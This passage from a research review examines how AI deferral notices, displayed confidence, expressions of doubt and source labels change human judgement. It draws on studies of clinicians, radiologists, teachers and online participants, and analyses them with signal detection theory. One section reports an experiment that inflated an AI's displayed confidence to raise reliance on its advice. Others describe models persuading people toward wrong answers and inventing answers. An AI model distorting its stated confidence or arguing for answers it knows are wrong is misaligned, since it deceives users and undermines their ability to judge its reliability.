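Missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice, and from 35% to 37% among those who had. This is only weak evidence that experience with AI protects people from misreading a deferral.

Jabbour and colleagues treated this analysis as exploratory. Only 37 of the clinicians in the deferral group had used AI before, and the confidence interval for their missed treatments runs from 24% to 52%. Clinicians could also count as experienced after using AI very little. Of the 78 experienced clinicians in the whole study, four said they used such tools for half of their patients or more, and three said they never used them. The experienced clinicians were older on average, more often male, and more often physicians than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, so something other than experience may explain the difference.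 The gap nearly disappears for diagnosis, where misses rose by eight points among newcomers and five among the experienced.

The effect of deferral varied little with length of training. Missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training.

The small rise in how difficult clinicians found the patients, from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 when the AI deferred, is weak evidence too. Clinicians who saw every prediction gave an average of 1.20, and a rise of 0.10 could come from one clinician in ten choosing a rating one step higher. Clinicians rated the whole patient, not the deferred condition, and they again saw the patients without AI first. Even if deferral does make a case feel harder, these ratings can't show that this led anyone to withhold a treatment.

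### When people don't know that an AI chose their cases

Unlike the camera-trap study, *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) included a group that worked on deferred cases without ever hearing about an AI. The 196 online participants each labelled 20 photographs with one of 16 categories, such as bear, boat or airplane. Visual noise made the photographs hard to recognise. The AI was trained on both the correct labels and earlier human answers, and it passed on the photographs that it predicted people were more likely than it was to label correctly.

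One group knew that the AI was deciding which photographs to pass on, and also saw five that the AI had already labelled. A second group received photographs from the same set the AI had passed on, but heard nothing about an AI. A control group got the same instructions as the second group, but its photographs were drawn at random from the full test set.

Participants who knew about the AI were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those who didn't know and 67.1% for the control group. The researchers report that delegation by an AI improves human performance whether or not people are aware of it.

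Nearly all of that improvement came from the choice of photographs. The control group and the unaware group differed only in which photographs they saw, and that accounts for 16.6 of the 17.4 points between the control group and the aware group. Awareness accounts for the other 0.8. Hemmer and colleagues also conclude that the changed task produced the gains. The experiment therefore shows that the AI picked out photographs that people label well, which is the purpose of a deferral rule, but not that a person labels the same photograph better because an AI passed it on. The AI alone would have been right on only 60% of the photographs it passed on. The published figures imply that these made up about 17% of the test set. The team's overall accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone.

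People who knew about the deferral did about as well as people who didn't, which is encouraging for retrospective simulation. But the estimated effect of knowing is imprecise. If the three groups were about equal in size, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +5 points, which includes the 3.5-point gain from the camera-trap study. The true effect could therefore be the same in both studies.

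Participants with deferred photographs were also more satisfied with the task, at about 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.35 in the control group. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the gains in both performance and satisfaction to self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their own ability to do the task, which averaged about 5.3 out of 7 in the two deferral groups and 4.6 in the control group. But participants rated their confidence after labelling the 20 photographs, so doing well may have made them more confident. In the researchers' statistical model, self-efficacy accounts for only about half a photograph of the 3.4-photograph gain in performance.

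### The mix of deferred cases can change accuracy too

The mix of cases that a deferral rule sends people can also change how they judge each one. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Everyone got the same instructions, but one group saw equal numbers of each type, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth ones.

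People did worse on whichever type was more common. They correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies in the balanced set, but 62% when smooth galaxies made up nine-tenths of the set. Overall accuracy was 75% with the balanced set and about 65% with either unbalanced set.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect a roughly even split and start to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, as students do in a multiple-choice exam when the answer keeps being "B". The averages fit this explanation. In the set that was 90% smooth, participants answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. The figure would have been about 67% if they had judged each picture as the balanced group did.

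Lopsided sets are a realistic concern because an AI tends to be least sure about types of case that were rare in its training data. The same researchers tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where one finding appeared in about 3% of the training images. When the AI deferred on 10% of all cases, it deferred on 38% to 48% of the X-rays with that finding.

### Why the message might help, do nothing or do harm

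The three experiments that announced a deferral compare as follows.

| Task | Participants | Message | Baseline | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting animals in camera-trap pictures | 198 online participants | "AI model deferred", on some pictures | 58.4% right with no message, by people who knew about the AI | 61.9% right, a significant gain of 3.5 points |
| Labelling distorted photographs | 196 online participants, in three groups | Notice that the AI had passed the photograph on, on every one they labelled | 83.7% right on the same pool, by people who had not heard of the AI | 84.5% right, no significant change |
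| Treating patients with acute respiratory failure | 259 clinicians, 134 of whom saw deferrals | Notice of deferral on one condition, usually beside scores for others | 62% right and 31% of needed treatments missed, before the AI was introduced | 55% right, not a significant change; 42% missed, a significant rise |

The camera-trap notice appeared on only some pictures, so people could take it as a sign that those pictures were difficult. Looking longer might then reveal a small animal.

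In the photograph study, every photograph that people labelled carried the notice, so the notice gave them no reason to treat one photograph differently from another. The AI had also picked photographs that people were good at labelling. People already got 84% right, so they had fewer mistakes to fix by taking extra care, and looking longer may not help much when noise has destroyed the detail.

The clinicians had to consider several conditions at once, and the AI still gave scores for some of them. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that a condition with a score comes to mind more easily than one without. If a high score for heart failure already explains why a patient is short of breath, a clinician may think less about pneumonia. Some clinicians may also have read the deferral as a negative finding, despite the knowledge check. People judging a camera-trap picture have only one question to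 answer, so no other answer on the screen can distract them.

These explanations fit the results, but researchers either proposed them afterwards or inferred them from comparing the designs. The studies also differ in their participants, deferral rules and baselines. One direct test would be to repeat the clinical study with all three scores withheld for some patients. If missed treatments returned to 31%, the visible scores would be the likely cause. A rate still near 42% would suggest that the message itself was responsible.

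### The same message can affect people differently

Opposite reactions can also offset each other in an average. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. One group received advice from the AI every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

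The 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest switched after 53.3% of recommendations if the AI had earlier withheld advice, compared with 38.2% if it had not. Everyone else switched after 68.1% if it had withheld advice and 73.4% if it had not. The two groups' reactions differed significantly, but the fall among the less confident group was not significant on its own. People's self-rated skill predicted how they reacted, but their actual accuracy did not.

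The acceptance rate seems to have been higher among self-rated experts whose AI sometimes withheld advice because it didn't fall as it did among those who always received advice. On decisions they had first got wrong, experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates (61% and 57%) before the AI first withheld any. Afterwards, the rate was 67% in the group with withheld advice and 41% in the group that always received it. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that weighing up a recommendation every time wears confident people out, but in their own analysis, having fewer recommendations to weigh up accounts for only about 2.3 points of the increase in acceptance.

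The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the message, because the group that always received advice had different instructions, and on the two matching decisions the AI recommended an alternative option even to people who had already chosen well. It also doesn't measure how accurate people were on the decisions without advice, whereas the other experiments measured accuracy on deferred cases. It does suggest that a deferral can affect cases on which the AI never defers. The clinical figures weakly suggest the same. When both groups saw the AI's mostly accurate predictions, clinicians who had met deferrals on other conditions chose the right treatment 83% of the time, compared with 81% for those who had seen every prediction.

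## How do an AI's answer, its stated confidence and its label affect judgement?

An AI's answer, its stated confidence and its label can each change what people decide on the same task. People who could consult an AI's answer almost stopped saying "I don't know", even though the answer was usually wrong. Showing the AI's confidence helped people who had a good AI and hurt people who had a poor one. Labelling a recommendation as coming from an AI had a smaller effect, which appeared for only one of two opposite kinds of error. People also gave the AI too little weight in several of these experiments.

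### An available answer replaces "I don't know"

People can often decline to decide a case, as when a fraud analyst asks a colleague or a radiologist orders another scan. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments, with 3,132 people in total, that tested whether access to an AI changes how often people decline.

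Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used was wrong almost every time. One group could consult the model and the other group had no AI. In the first experiment, the model answered live. In the next three, people who asked for advice saw one of its saved answers. In the last experiment, a saved answer appeared without their asking.

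The table shows the percentage of questions that participants declined to answer. In the last two columns, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Experiment | Participants | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44 | 3 | – | – |
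| 2 | 812 | 17 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| 3 | 843 | 32 | 2 | 41 | 8 |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 853 | 35 | 1 | 39 | 7 |

When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. Average confidence, measured only in experiment 2, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

In experiment 3, with no money at stake, people without an AI declined to answer 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. With the AI available, people declined 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. Wrong answers rose by 47 percentage points, about 30 from fewer "I don't know" responses and 17 from fewer correct answers.

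Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the drop in "I don't know" answers, because the advice was bad. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often got every question right except the hardest, so people used to such assistants had some reason to expect good advice. Much of the drop would be welcome if the AI were usually right, but nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much in that case. The 17-point loss of correct answers is harder to excuse, since those people could have done better by ignoring the advice.

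Financial incentives helped a little. People with access to the AI consulted it less often when errors cost them money (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in experiment 3), and they gave more correct answers (16% instead of 11%). Incentives also made people more willing to decline to answer, by similar amounts with and without the AI, although the researchers had predicted a smaller effect with it. But people with the AI still declined far too rarely, since with these stakes answering gains money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. A calculation from the published rates puts the loss in experiment 4 at about 4 cents per person over the six questions without the AI and about 39 cents with it.

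Even without an AI or money, people declined between 17% and 44% of the same six questions across the experiments. The lowest figure comes from experiment 2, which asked for a confidence rating after every answer, and the researchers suspect that this request encouraged guessing. A record of how often people said "I don't know" may therefore be a poor guide to how often they will say it in another session, even one without an AI.

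An AI can also argue for its answer rather than just state it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed two-choice questions about physics, probability and logic with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Without feedback on who was right, participants were no better at resisting a model that had always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded them 48% of the time, while a model that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. When participants got feedback after each question, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. A conversation was also substantially more persuasive than a single line naming the answer, so experiments that show only the AI's answer may understate a chatbot's influence.

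### People can also give an AI too little weight

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people moved towards advice less than they should have. Participants dated paintings, recognised cities from photographs, spotted sarcasm and guessed people's incomes from census data, choosing between two possible answers each time. They marked their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, then saw the advice on the same scale and could move their marker. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without advice.

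The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except in the last column. That column shows how far people moved from their first answers towards the advice, as a share of the full distance.

| Task | Before advice | After advice | The advice itself | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7 | 75.5 | 90.1 | 45 |
| Cities | 70.7 | 77.1 | 87.5 | 38 |
| Sarcasm | 72.7 | 76.1 | 78.1 | 63 |
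| Income | 70.1 | 73.6 | 78.1 | 44 |

The last column is also an estimate of c in the formula used for the camera-trap results, where the change in accuracy is c × (A − H). People knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time, yet they switched to it in only about half of the cases where they disagreed with it. They would have scored higher on all four tasks if they had copied the advice every time.

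Vodrahalli and colleagues then tried to correct this by making the advice look more certain. They trained a model on the first participants' behaviour to predict when somebody would move the marker and how far. With it, they searched for the distortion of the displayed confidence that would make people's final answers best. If a is the advice's original confidence expressed as log-odds, the displayed confidence is

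1 / (1 + e^−(αa + β)).

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 1, advice at 60% confidence appears as 80%, and no advice appears below 73%. The recommended answer stays the same.

New participants were randomly shown either the AI's honest confidence or an inflated version. Seeing the inflated confidence raised participants' final accuracy and their confidence in the correct answer on nearly all the tasks. In a further group in the UK, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

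Going by the formula, this probably worked because the advice was more accurate than the people, so almost anything that made them follow it more often would raise their scores. With an AI less accurate than its users, the same inflated confidence should lower their scores. The researchers acknowledge that their display can mislead people and say that the method isn't suitable for practical use. The experiment shows that honest confidence figures don't automatically lead people to the best decisions.

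Professionals can also underuse an AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

### Showing confidence changes which answers people accept

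Vodrahalli and colleagues always displayed some level of confidence. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) compared showing the AI's confidence with hiding it. Its 135 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. They answered alone for each photograph, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. Some saw only the AI's top choice, while others saw the categories shaded green, with darker shades for higher confidence. Each participant worked with one of three AIs, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate.

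| AI | Odds of a correct final answer when confidence was shown | Odds of switching to a new answer when confidence was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| Similar to people | no significant change | 41% higher |
| Better than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

At these odds, someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would lose about six percentage points of accuracy with the weak AI and gain about three with the strong one.

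In the bottom row, people with the strong AI switched less when they saw its confidence, yet scored higher. Because the AI was better than they were, switching less often across the board should have lowered their scores. They probably became more selective, ignoring the AI when its stated confidence was low and they felt sure themselves. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

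With the weak AI, people switched more and scored lower. The researchers suspect that its confidence was misleading, because it was the worst calibrated of the three. (An AI is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.) But it was also the weakest of the three, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from the effect of weaker answers. The shading also showed the AI's second and third choices, which could have helped or distracted people regardless of the confidence.

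Even so, average accuracy rose between the first and final answers with all three AIs, including the one that was less accurate than its users. This differs from the camera-trap study, in which a weaker AI's prediction lowered accuracy. Participants here switched mostly when they were unsure, and the AI may have correctly identified some of the photographs that confused them.

### When a language model puts its doubt into words

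The words a chatbot uses to express uncertainty can greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on one beginning "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", although few speakers would distinguish sharply between them. Every published rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so differences as small as that may be noise. The figures also don't show whether people relied on the right answers.

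A much larger experiment found that signs of confidence had only a small effect on how accurate people thought a chatbot's reply was. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot reply about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some replies were plainly wrong, such as the advice to water a snake plant every day. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", or a remark that experts agree. They rated the accuracy of high-confidence replies at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. The effect was similar for right and wrong replies.

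A drop in stated confidence from 85% to 30% ought to change a reader's rating by more than 0.15 on a five-point scale, so participants seem to have underused the information. Each saw only one reply and had no second figure for comparison. The eight chatbot users the researchers interviewed also disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer is right, others as the proportion of the answer that is accurate or comes from the cited source. The experiment measured how accurate participants thought the reply was, and they made no decision of their own.

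In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), showing people a language model's uncertainty didn't reliably improve their accuracy, however detailed the display. The study gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with the model's answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word, with doubtful words shaded red. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays didn't increase agreement but lowered people's confidence in their own answers, and the step-by-step version also made them check outside sources less. The three displays also differed in format (a bar, a diagram and coloured text), so the level of detail may not be the only cause of their different effects.

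*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows most directly what an expression of doubt has to do. The experiment used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI places it on a board the person can't see. The 210 participants took the person's role and said whether they would accept each move, undo it, question it or give a clearer instruction. They all judged the same moves, in which the AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. The researchers varied the AI's message, and a further group saw the board instead.

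| Message | Accepted correct moves (%) | Accepted wrong moves (%) | Right decisions overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79 | 78 | 43 |
| With an exact description of the chosen piece | 79 | 57 | 56 |
| Description, plus doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 74 | 36 | 67 |
| Description, plus doubt wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60 | 50 | 54 |

The last column is a calculation from the published rates. It weights correct and wrong moves by how often they occurred and counts any challenge to a correct move as a mistake.

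With the original messages, people couldn't tell good moves from bad ones. A plain description of the chosen piece improved their decisions a lot, without any mention of confidence, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Expressing doubt only about wrong moves improved decisions further, but the researchers had to already know which moves were wrong, as in Jabbour and colleagues' study of deferral. When the doubt followed the AI's own uncertainty, people accepted 19 points fewer correct moves than with the description alone and only 7 points fewer wrong ones. On these moves, the AI's uncertainty predicted which were wrong no better than chance, so heeding the doubt led people to reject correct moves.

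Participants judged recordings, so the figures describe what they said they would do. In a live game, asking the AI a question might have led to a correction, so expressing even misplaced doubt could have had some use.

### The same recommendation with a different label

Jones and colleagues found that language models persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But the models and the humans wrote their own arguments, so the gap may reflect better arguments as well as a different attitude to the source. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers have to keep the content fixed and change only its stated source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,601 people in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, and found that messages labelled as AI-generated were no less persuasive. They measured agreement with a message, which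 can change without anyone becoming more accurate.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) measured how accurately 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved 2. A checklist showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting.

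The outcome was the "grading fairness gap", the absolute difference between the teacher's own mark and the fair one. Despite its name, it doesn't compare groups of students. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

In the harsh version, the average gap was 1.39 points when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%, which is their headline figure. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. In the lenient version, the gap was 1.93 with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that chance could easily explain.

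The AI label therefore made teachers less accurate, but only when the mistake hurt the student, and by a fraction of a mark. Under both labels, the teachers' error was several times larger than the difference between the labels. Seeing the suggested 5 may have caused some of that error, but the experiment can't measure this effect because every teacher saw a suggested mark.

It is less clear why the label had this effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the effect in the harsh version to teachers seeing the AI as a more able grader. But teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

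## Why would a message change someone's judgement?

No single explanation fits all the experiments. A message may show people where effort is worthwhile, or how much weight to give the AI's answer. When the AI defers a case to them, people may take this as a hint that nothing is wrong, or gain confidence because the AI chose them. An AI that filters cases can also affect judgement without any message, by changing how often people see what they are looking for. These explanations predict different patterns of error, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

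### Separating ability from readiness to say yes

Two radiologists can miss the same share of tumours for different reasons. One may be poor at telling tumours from healthy tissue, while the other is good at it but reports a tumour only when nearly certain. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of yes-or-no decisions, separates these two problems. It assumes that each case gives the person a weaker or stronger impression that the target, here a tumour, is present. Impressions are stronger on average when the target is present, but because of random variation, some cases without a target give a stronger impression than some cases with one. The person says "yes" when the impression exceeds a cut-off.

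Let H be the hit rate (one minus the false negative rate) and F the false positive rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well someone tells the two kinds of case apart, and is 0 for someone who is guessing. The criterion, c, measures which answer someone leans towards, and is positive for "no" and negative for "yes".

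Without AI, the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed 31% of the treatments that were needed and gave 40% of those that weren't. Their hit rate (H) was therefore 0.69 and their false-alarm rate (F) was 0.40. The corresponding z-values are 0.50 and −0.25, which give d′ = 0.75 and c = −0.12. The table shows the results of the same calculation for the other published error rates.

| Decision | Screen | H | F | d′ | c |
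|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | No AI | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| Treatment | AI deferred | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.43 | +0.01 |
| Treatment | Misleading prediction | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| Diagnosis | No AI | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.86 | +0.15 |
| Diagnosis | AI deferred | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.91 | +0.35 |
| Diagnosis | Misleading prediction | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Deferral made clinicians less ready to diagnose a condition or to treat it. It also made them worse at telling who needed treatment, but not at telling who had the condition. This difference may arise because treatment decisions also depend on how a clinician weighs the risks of a drug.

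The calculation doesn't account for differences between clinicians or between cases, which can distort d′. Suppose two clinicians each have a d′ of 1, but one treats very readily (c = −1) and the other very reluctantly (c = +1). Pooling their error rates gives a d′ of 0.62. Deferral could therefore have lowered the pooled d′ by making some clinicians more willing to treat and others less willing, even if nobody became worse at telling patients apart. The fall from 0.75 to 0.43 is also uncertain, because its margin of error would be about as large as the fall even if every judgement were independent.

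Clinicians may still have examined the evidence even though their d′ was very low with misleading predictions. The AI was wrong about nearly all of these conditions, so leaning towards its answer meant answering "no" more often for sick patients and "yes" more often for healthy ones. A shift of about a third of a standard deviation towards the AI's answer would be enough to lower d′ from 0.75 to 0.10.

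### Does a message direct people's effort?

*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that people tend to avoid mental effort when they have a choice. If people weigh the effort against its likely benefit, a message that marks a case as safe could persuade them to move on, and one that marks it as difficult could persuade them to look longer, which should raise d′.

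Radiologists in Germany's breast screening programme spent less time on mammograms that an AI had tagged as "normal". *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 119 radiologists and 461,818 women. The AI tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. Radiologists using the AI's viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 seconds on examinations without a tag. But the tagged examinations were probably easier, and the software couldn't time radiologists who worked without the AI, so radiologists might have read these examinations just as quickly without the tag.

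The study's counts are another hint that radiologists looked less carefully. Among examinations that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 when at least one of the two readers used the AI's viewer. When neither did, they found 25 in 107,164, nearly twice the rate. Yet they recalled slightly more of these women for further tests when they used the viewer (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8). If the tag had only made them more reluctant to say "yes", recalls should have fallen too. This comparison is based on 45 cancers and isn't adjusted for differences between the groups, and radiologists chose when to use the viewer. Across all examinations, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that detection was 17.6% higher with AI support.

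Effort could also plausibly explain the camera-trap result, in which a deferral notice raised accuracy by 3.5 points. A change in criterion could have produced the same gain, but only if people had been strongly biased without the notice. Under the signal detection model, they would have had to report an animal in at most about a fifth of the pictures, when half contained one, or be equally biased the other way. Such a bias is possible with pictures this difficult, but it seems extreme.

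Extra effort fits the clinicians' results less well, since their d′ did not clearly rise on either measure. Jabbour and colleagues recorded only the time for the whole survey, a median of 20 minutes in the deferral group and 19 in the group that saw every prediction. A difference in time spent on individual conditions could easily fail to show up in those totals, and the deferral group also answered an extra question about what a deferral meant.

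### Do people weigh the AI's confidence against their own?

When two people disagree, they can follow whoever is surer. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested this with pairs who had to say which of two brief displays contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each partner answered alone, and they talked whenever they disagreed. The results fitted a model in which each partner conveys the strength of their impression relative to their own noise, and the pair acts on the sum. If s₁ and s₂ are the partners' sensitivities, the pair's sensitivity is

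s = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

The signals add up, while the combined noise grows only by a factor of √2. Two equally sensitive partners therefore do 41% better together than alone. But if one partner has only 30% of the other's sensitivity, the pair does only 92% as well as the better partner would alone. The weaker partner feels as sure as the stronger one, without realising how noisy their own impressions are. When the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display, most pairs with very unequal sensitivities did worse than their better member.

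For this to work, the partners have to share how confident they are. In another experiment, partners could exchange only their answers, and pairs did no better than the better partner alone, even though they found out the right answer each time. A screen that reads "AI model predicts no animal present" likewise gives an answer without showing how sure the AI is.

The camera-trap study supports this explanation. People moved towards the AI's answer more when they were unsure of their own, and the AI's wrong predictions seem to have done no harm when a deferral notice showed that it was uncertain. But people often weigh confidence badly, as participants in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues did when they underused good advice.

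Following whoever is more confident also has limits. *Does interaction matter?* reports that taking the more confident answer works as well as discussion when two people are equally reliable, but less well when they aren't. A person and an AI may differ greatly in reliability. Weighing confidence also can't explain why a deferral notice helped when the screen showed no prediction, since people had no AI answer to weigh.

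### Is a deferral reassuring, or flattering?

If people read a deferral as a hint that nothing is wrong, c should rise and d′ should stay the same. The clinicians' diagnoses fit this pattern closely, and their treatment decisions fit it partly. The clinicians had passed a check on what a deferral meant, but it had only three options, and nobody could continue without choosing the right one. Passing it therefore doesn't show that they remembered the answer while treating a patient.

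An experiment with mammograms shows that people find an explicit all-clear more reassuring than no message. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked 152 non-experts to search 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a simulated cancer. A computer flagged 20 of the cancers, but also 90 healthy mammograms. Some participants saw no message on the other mammograms, while the rest saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Participants who saw a message on every mammogram missed more cancers overall, and their misses rose more when the computer failed to flag a cancer. Both groups had about the same rate of false alarms.

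Participants also had a higher d′ when the flag read "Cancer Present" than when it read "Cancer Likely", although both flags were equally accurate. They missed the fewest cancers when the flag read "Cancer Present" and the other mammograms had no message. With "Cancer Likely" flags and no message on the others, they missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which remains unexplained. No group worked without a computer's advice, so the experiment can't show whether the absence of a message was reassuring. It also didn't test a deferral message, which clinicians might treat as either no message or a weak "absent".

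Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that conditions with a visible score come to mind more easily than a deferred one. This also predicts a higher c for the deferred condition, but only while other scores are on the screen.

There is less evidence that people gain confidence from being chosen. In the photograph study by Hemmer and colleagues, people who received deferred photographs felt more capable than the control group, even if they hadn't been told that an AI was choosing. Those who hadn't been told can't have felt chosen, so the easier photographs are a better explanation. The clinicians who saw deferrals rated their patients as slightly harder, which doesn't suggest that they felt more confident either.

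### When only the mix of cases changes

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiments, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of search displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

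Some of this rise is what we should expect from someone trying to make as few errors as possible. If a share p of cases contain the target, the criterion that minimises total errors is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

For a person with a d′ of 3, the best criterion is 0 when half the cases contain a target, and the person misses about 7% of targets. When only 1% of cases contain a target, the best criterion is 1.53, and the person misses about 51% of them. Saying "no" more often makes sense when "no" is nearly always right, but it is a bad policy if a missed tumour does far more harm than a false alarm.

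Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, people's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while d′ showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

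The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. The most common feedback is then "correct, no target", so people keep seeing that targets are rare. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories often shift the other way and put more items in the rare category. This resembles the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, in which people did worse on the more common type.

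Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from this effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, and Patterson and Kunar cite a study that linked low prevalence to cancers missed by expert mammographers in a clinic. But radiologists rarely learn right away whether they were right, so laboratory studies that give constant feedback may overstate how large the effect is in hospitals.

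An AI that removes safe cases makes targets more common among the rest. In the German screening data, radiologists found cancer in 0.62% of all examinations, but in 1.42% of those the AI didn't consider normal. If radiologists read only the second group, the low-prevalence effect suggests they would say "yes" more readily, missing fewer cancers but raising more false alarms. An AI that handled the obvious cancers would have the opposite effect, because the cancers left for people would be rarer and harder to spot.

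Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody read the examinations tagged as normal, cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher than in screening without AI, and recalls would be 15% lower. But their retrospective simulation assumes that radiologists would judge the remaining 43% of examinations exactly as they did when these were mixed with the ones tagged as normal. If seeing cancer more often made them more willing to recall women, recalls would fall by less.

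Trials of AI triage haven't yet shown whether a radiologist would judge the same mammogram differently in a different mix of examinations. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that triage left cancer detection almost unchanged and cut recalls by 11%. But each study had set its AI's threshold to preserve the programme's usual detection rate, and recalls also depend on how many low-risk examinations people skip. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that recalls fell by about 20% in some programmes and rose by 13% in another, probably because of the threshold and the rule for settling disagreements.

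The camera-trap experiment showed the same pictures with every message, so the mix of cases can't explain why results differed between messages. The mix could still make a live team's performance differ from what old records predict.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | Expected change in judgement | Measurement that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| People put effort where the message suggests | d′ rises on cases marked as hard and falls on cases marked as safe | Time and eye movements on the same cases with different messages |
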